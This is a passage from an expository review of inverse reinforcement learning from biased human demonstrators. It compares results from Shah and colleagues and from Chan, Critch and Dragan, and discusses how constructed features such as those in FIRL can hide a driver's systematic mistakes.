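In the last column, the exact planner earned between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent with steady biases and no noise, even though it assumed the demonstrator was rational. With plain Boltzmann noise it earned 8.7 per cent. In these grids, random mistakes reduced the planner's earnings far more than systematic ones did. Shah and colleagues suggest that systematic biases did less harm because the learner can find out where the best location is and go there, as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches it. The river driver's bias does more harm because it determines the choice that the learner has to copy.

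### When a bias reveals more than perfect behaviour

An optimal demonstrator can reveal less about its reward than one that errs systematically. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a grid with a large reward beyond a hole and a small reward nearby. A rational agent makes the detour to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or 0. An agent with a short planning horizon goes for the small reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so its behaviour reveals the small reward's value.

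Chan and colleagues simulated several biases by changing one part of the planning equation at a time, such as the discounting or the beliefs about what happens next. They measured the probability that a learner with the correct model of the bias assigned to the true reward. On small random problems, given enough data, every bias except the one modelled on loss aversion had some strength at which it was more informative about the reward than rational behaviour.

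The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. With a planning horizon of 7 steps, the car behaved much the same under all four, and the learner gained almost no information. With a horizon of 3 steps, the learner gained 0.696 units, about as much as narrowing four possible rewards to two (ln 2, or 0.693).

This benefit depends on modeling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, the learner often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than the Boltzmann assumption in many cases.

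These results seem to conflict with the small losses that Shah and colleagues found for steady biases because the two studies use different scores. Shah's group measured the reward a machine earned, so a wrong reward did no harm if it led the machine to the right place. Chan's group penalised confident errors. With 64 possible rewards, giving the true one a probability of 1 per cent brings a penalty of 4.61, which is more than the 4.16 (ln 64) for ignoring the data.

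### Evidence from real people

Simulated demonstrators are convenient because their true rewards are known. Chan and colleagues explain that experiments with people are difficult because researchers can't assign a participant a single bias or observe the participant's true reward. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this, since their answers may also be biased. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models, which suggests that these models fit people imperfectly.

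Recent papers study a wider range of biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies biases in what people pay attention to, which matters for driving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticizes earlier models of bias for assuming a fixed policy. If the river driver tries the main road one evening and finds that it takes 8 minutes, the later trips will contradict the earlier ones, and a fixed-policy model has to average the two. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines false beliefs in a related setting, where people compare a system's outputs instead of demonstrating a task.

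### What constructed features add to the problem

None of these studies combines a biased demonstrator with the automatic feature construction that MMPBoost, LEARCH and FIRL use, so what follows is inference from their results.

As with the rain at the junction, a feature can hide the driver's mistake. Once the algorithm can use "beside a river" as a feature, the slack that would have indicated a problem disappears. Held-out trips by the same driver then seem to support the wrong explanation, because they contain the same mistake.

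With enough features, an algorithm could reward each demonstrated action and nothing else, which is the fourth pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. FIRL's search for the smallest tree makes this less likely, but it gives little protection against the river bonus, which needs only a single test on one feature.

Flexible features may also remove the restriction that Skalse and Abate hope will help. A reward that depends only on travel time and the presence of police cannot contain an arbitrary function h of the state, but a reward built from thousands of conjunctions can approximate one. A designer who limits the features to prevent this may exclude the true reward, as the linear methods did in the police example.

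The more promising remedy is to collect data in which the bias and the preference lead to different behaviour. Someone could tell the driver that the roadworks have ended, or record drivers who never knew about them. A driver who held a false belief would switch to the main road, and one who likes the river would not. This inference still assumes that people change their plans when they learn they were wrong, but that normative assumption is much weaker than optimality.
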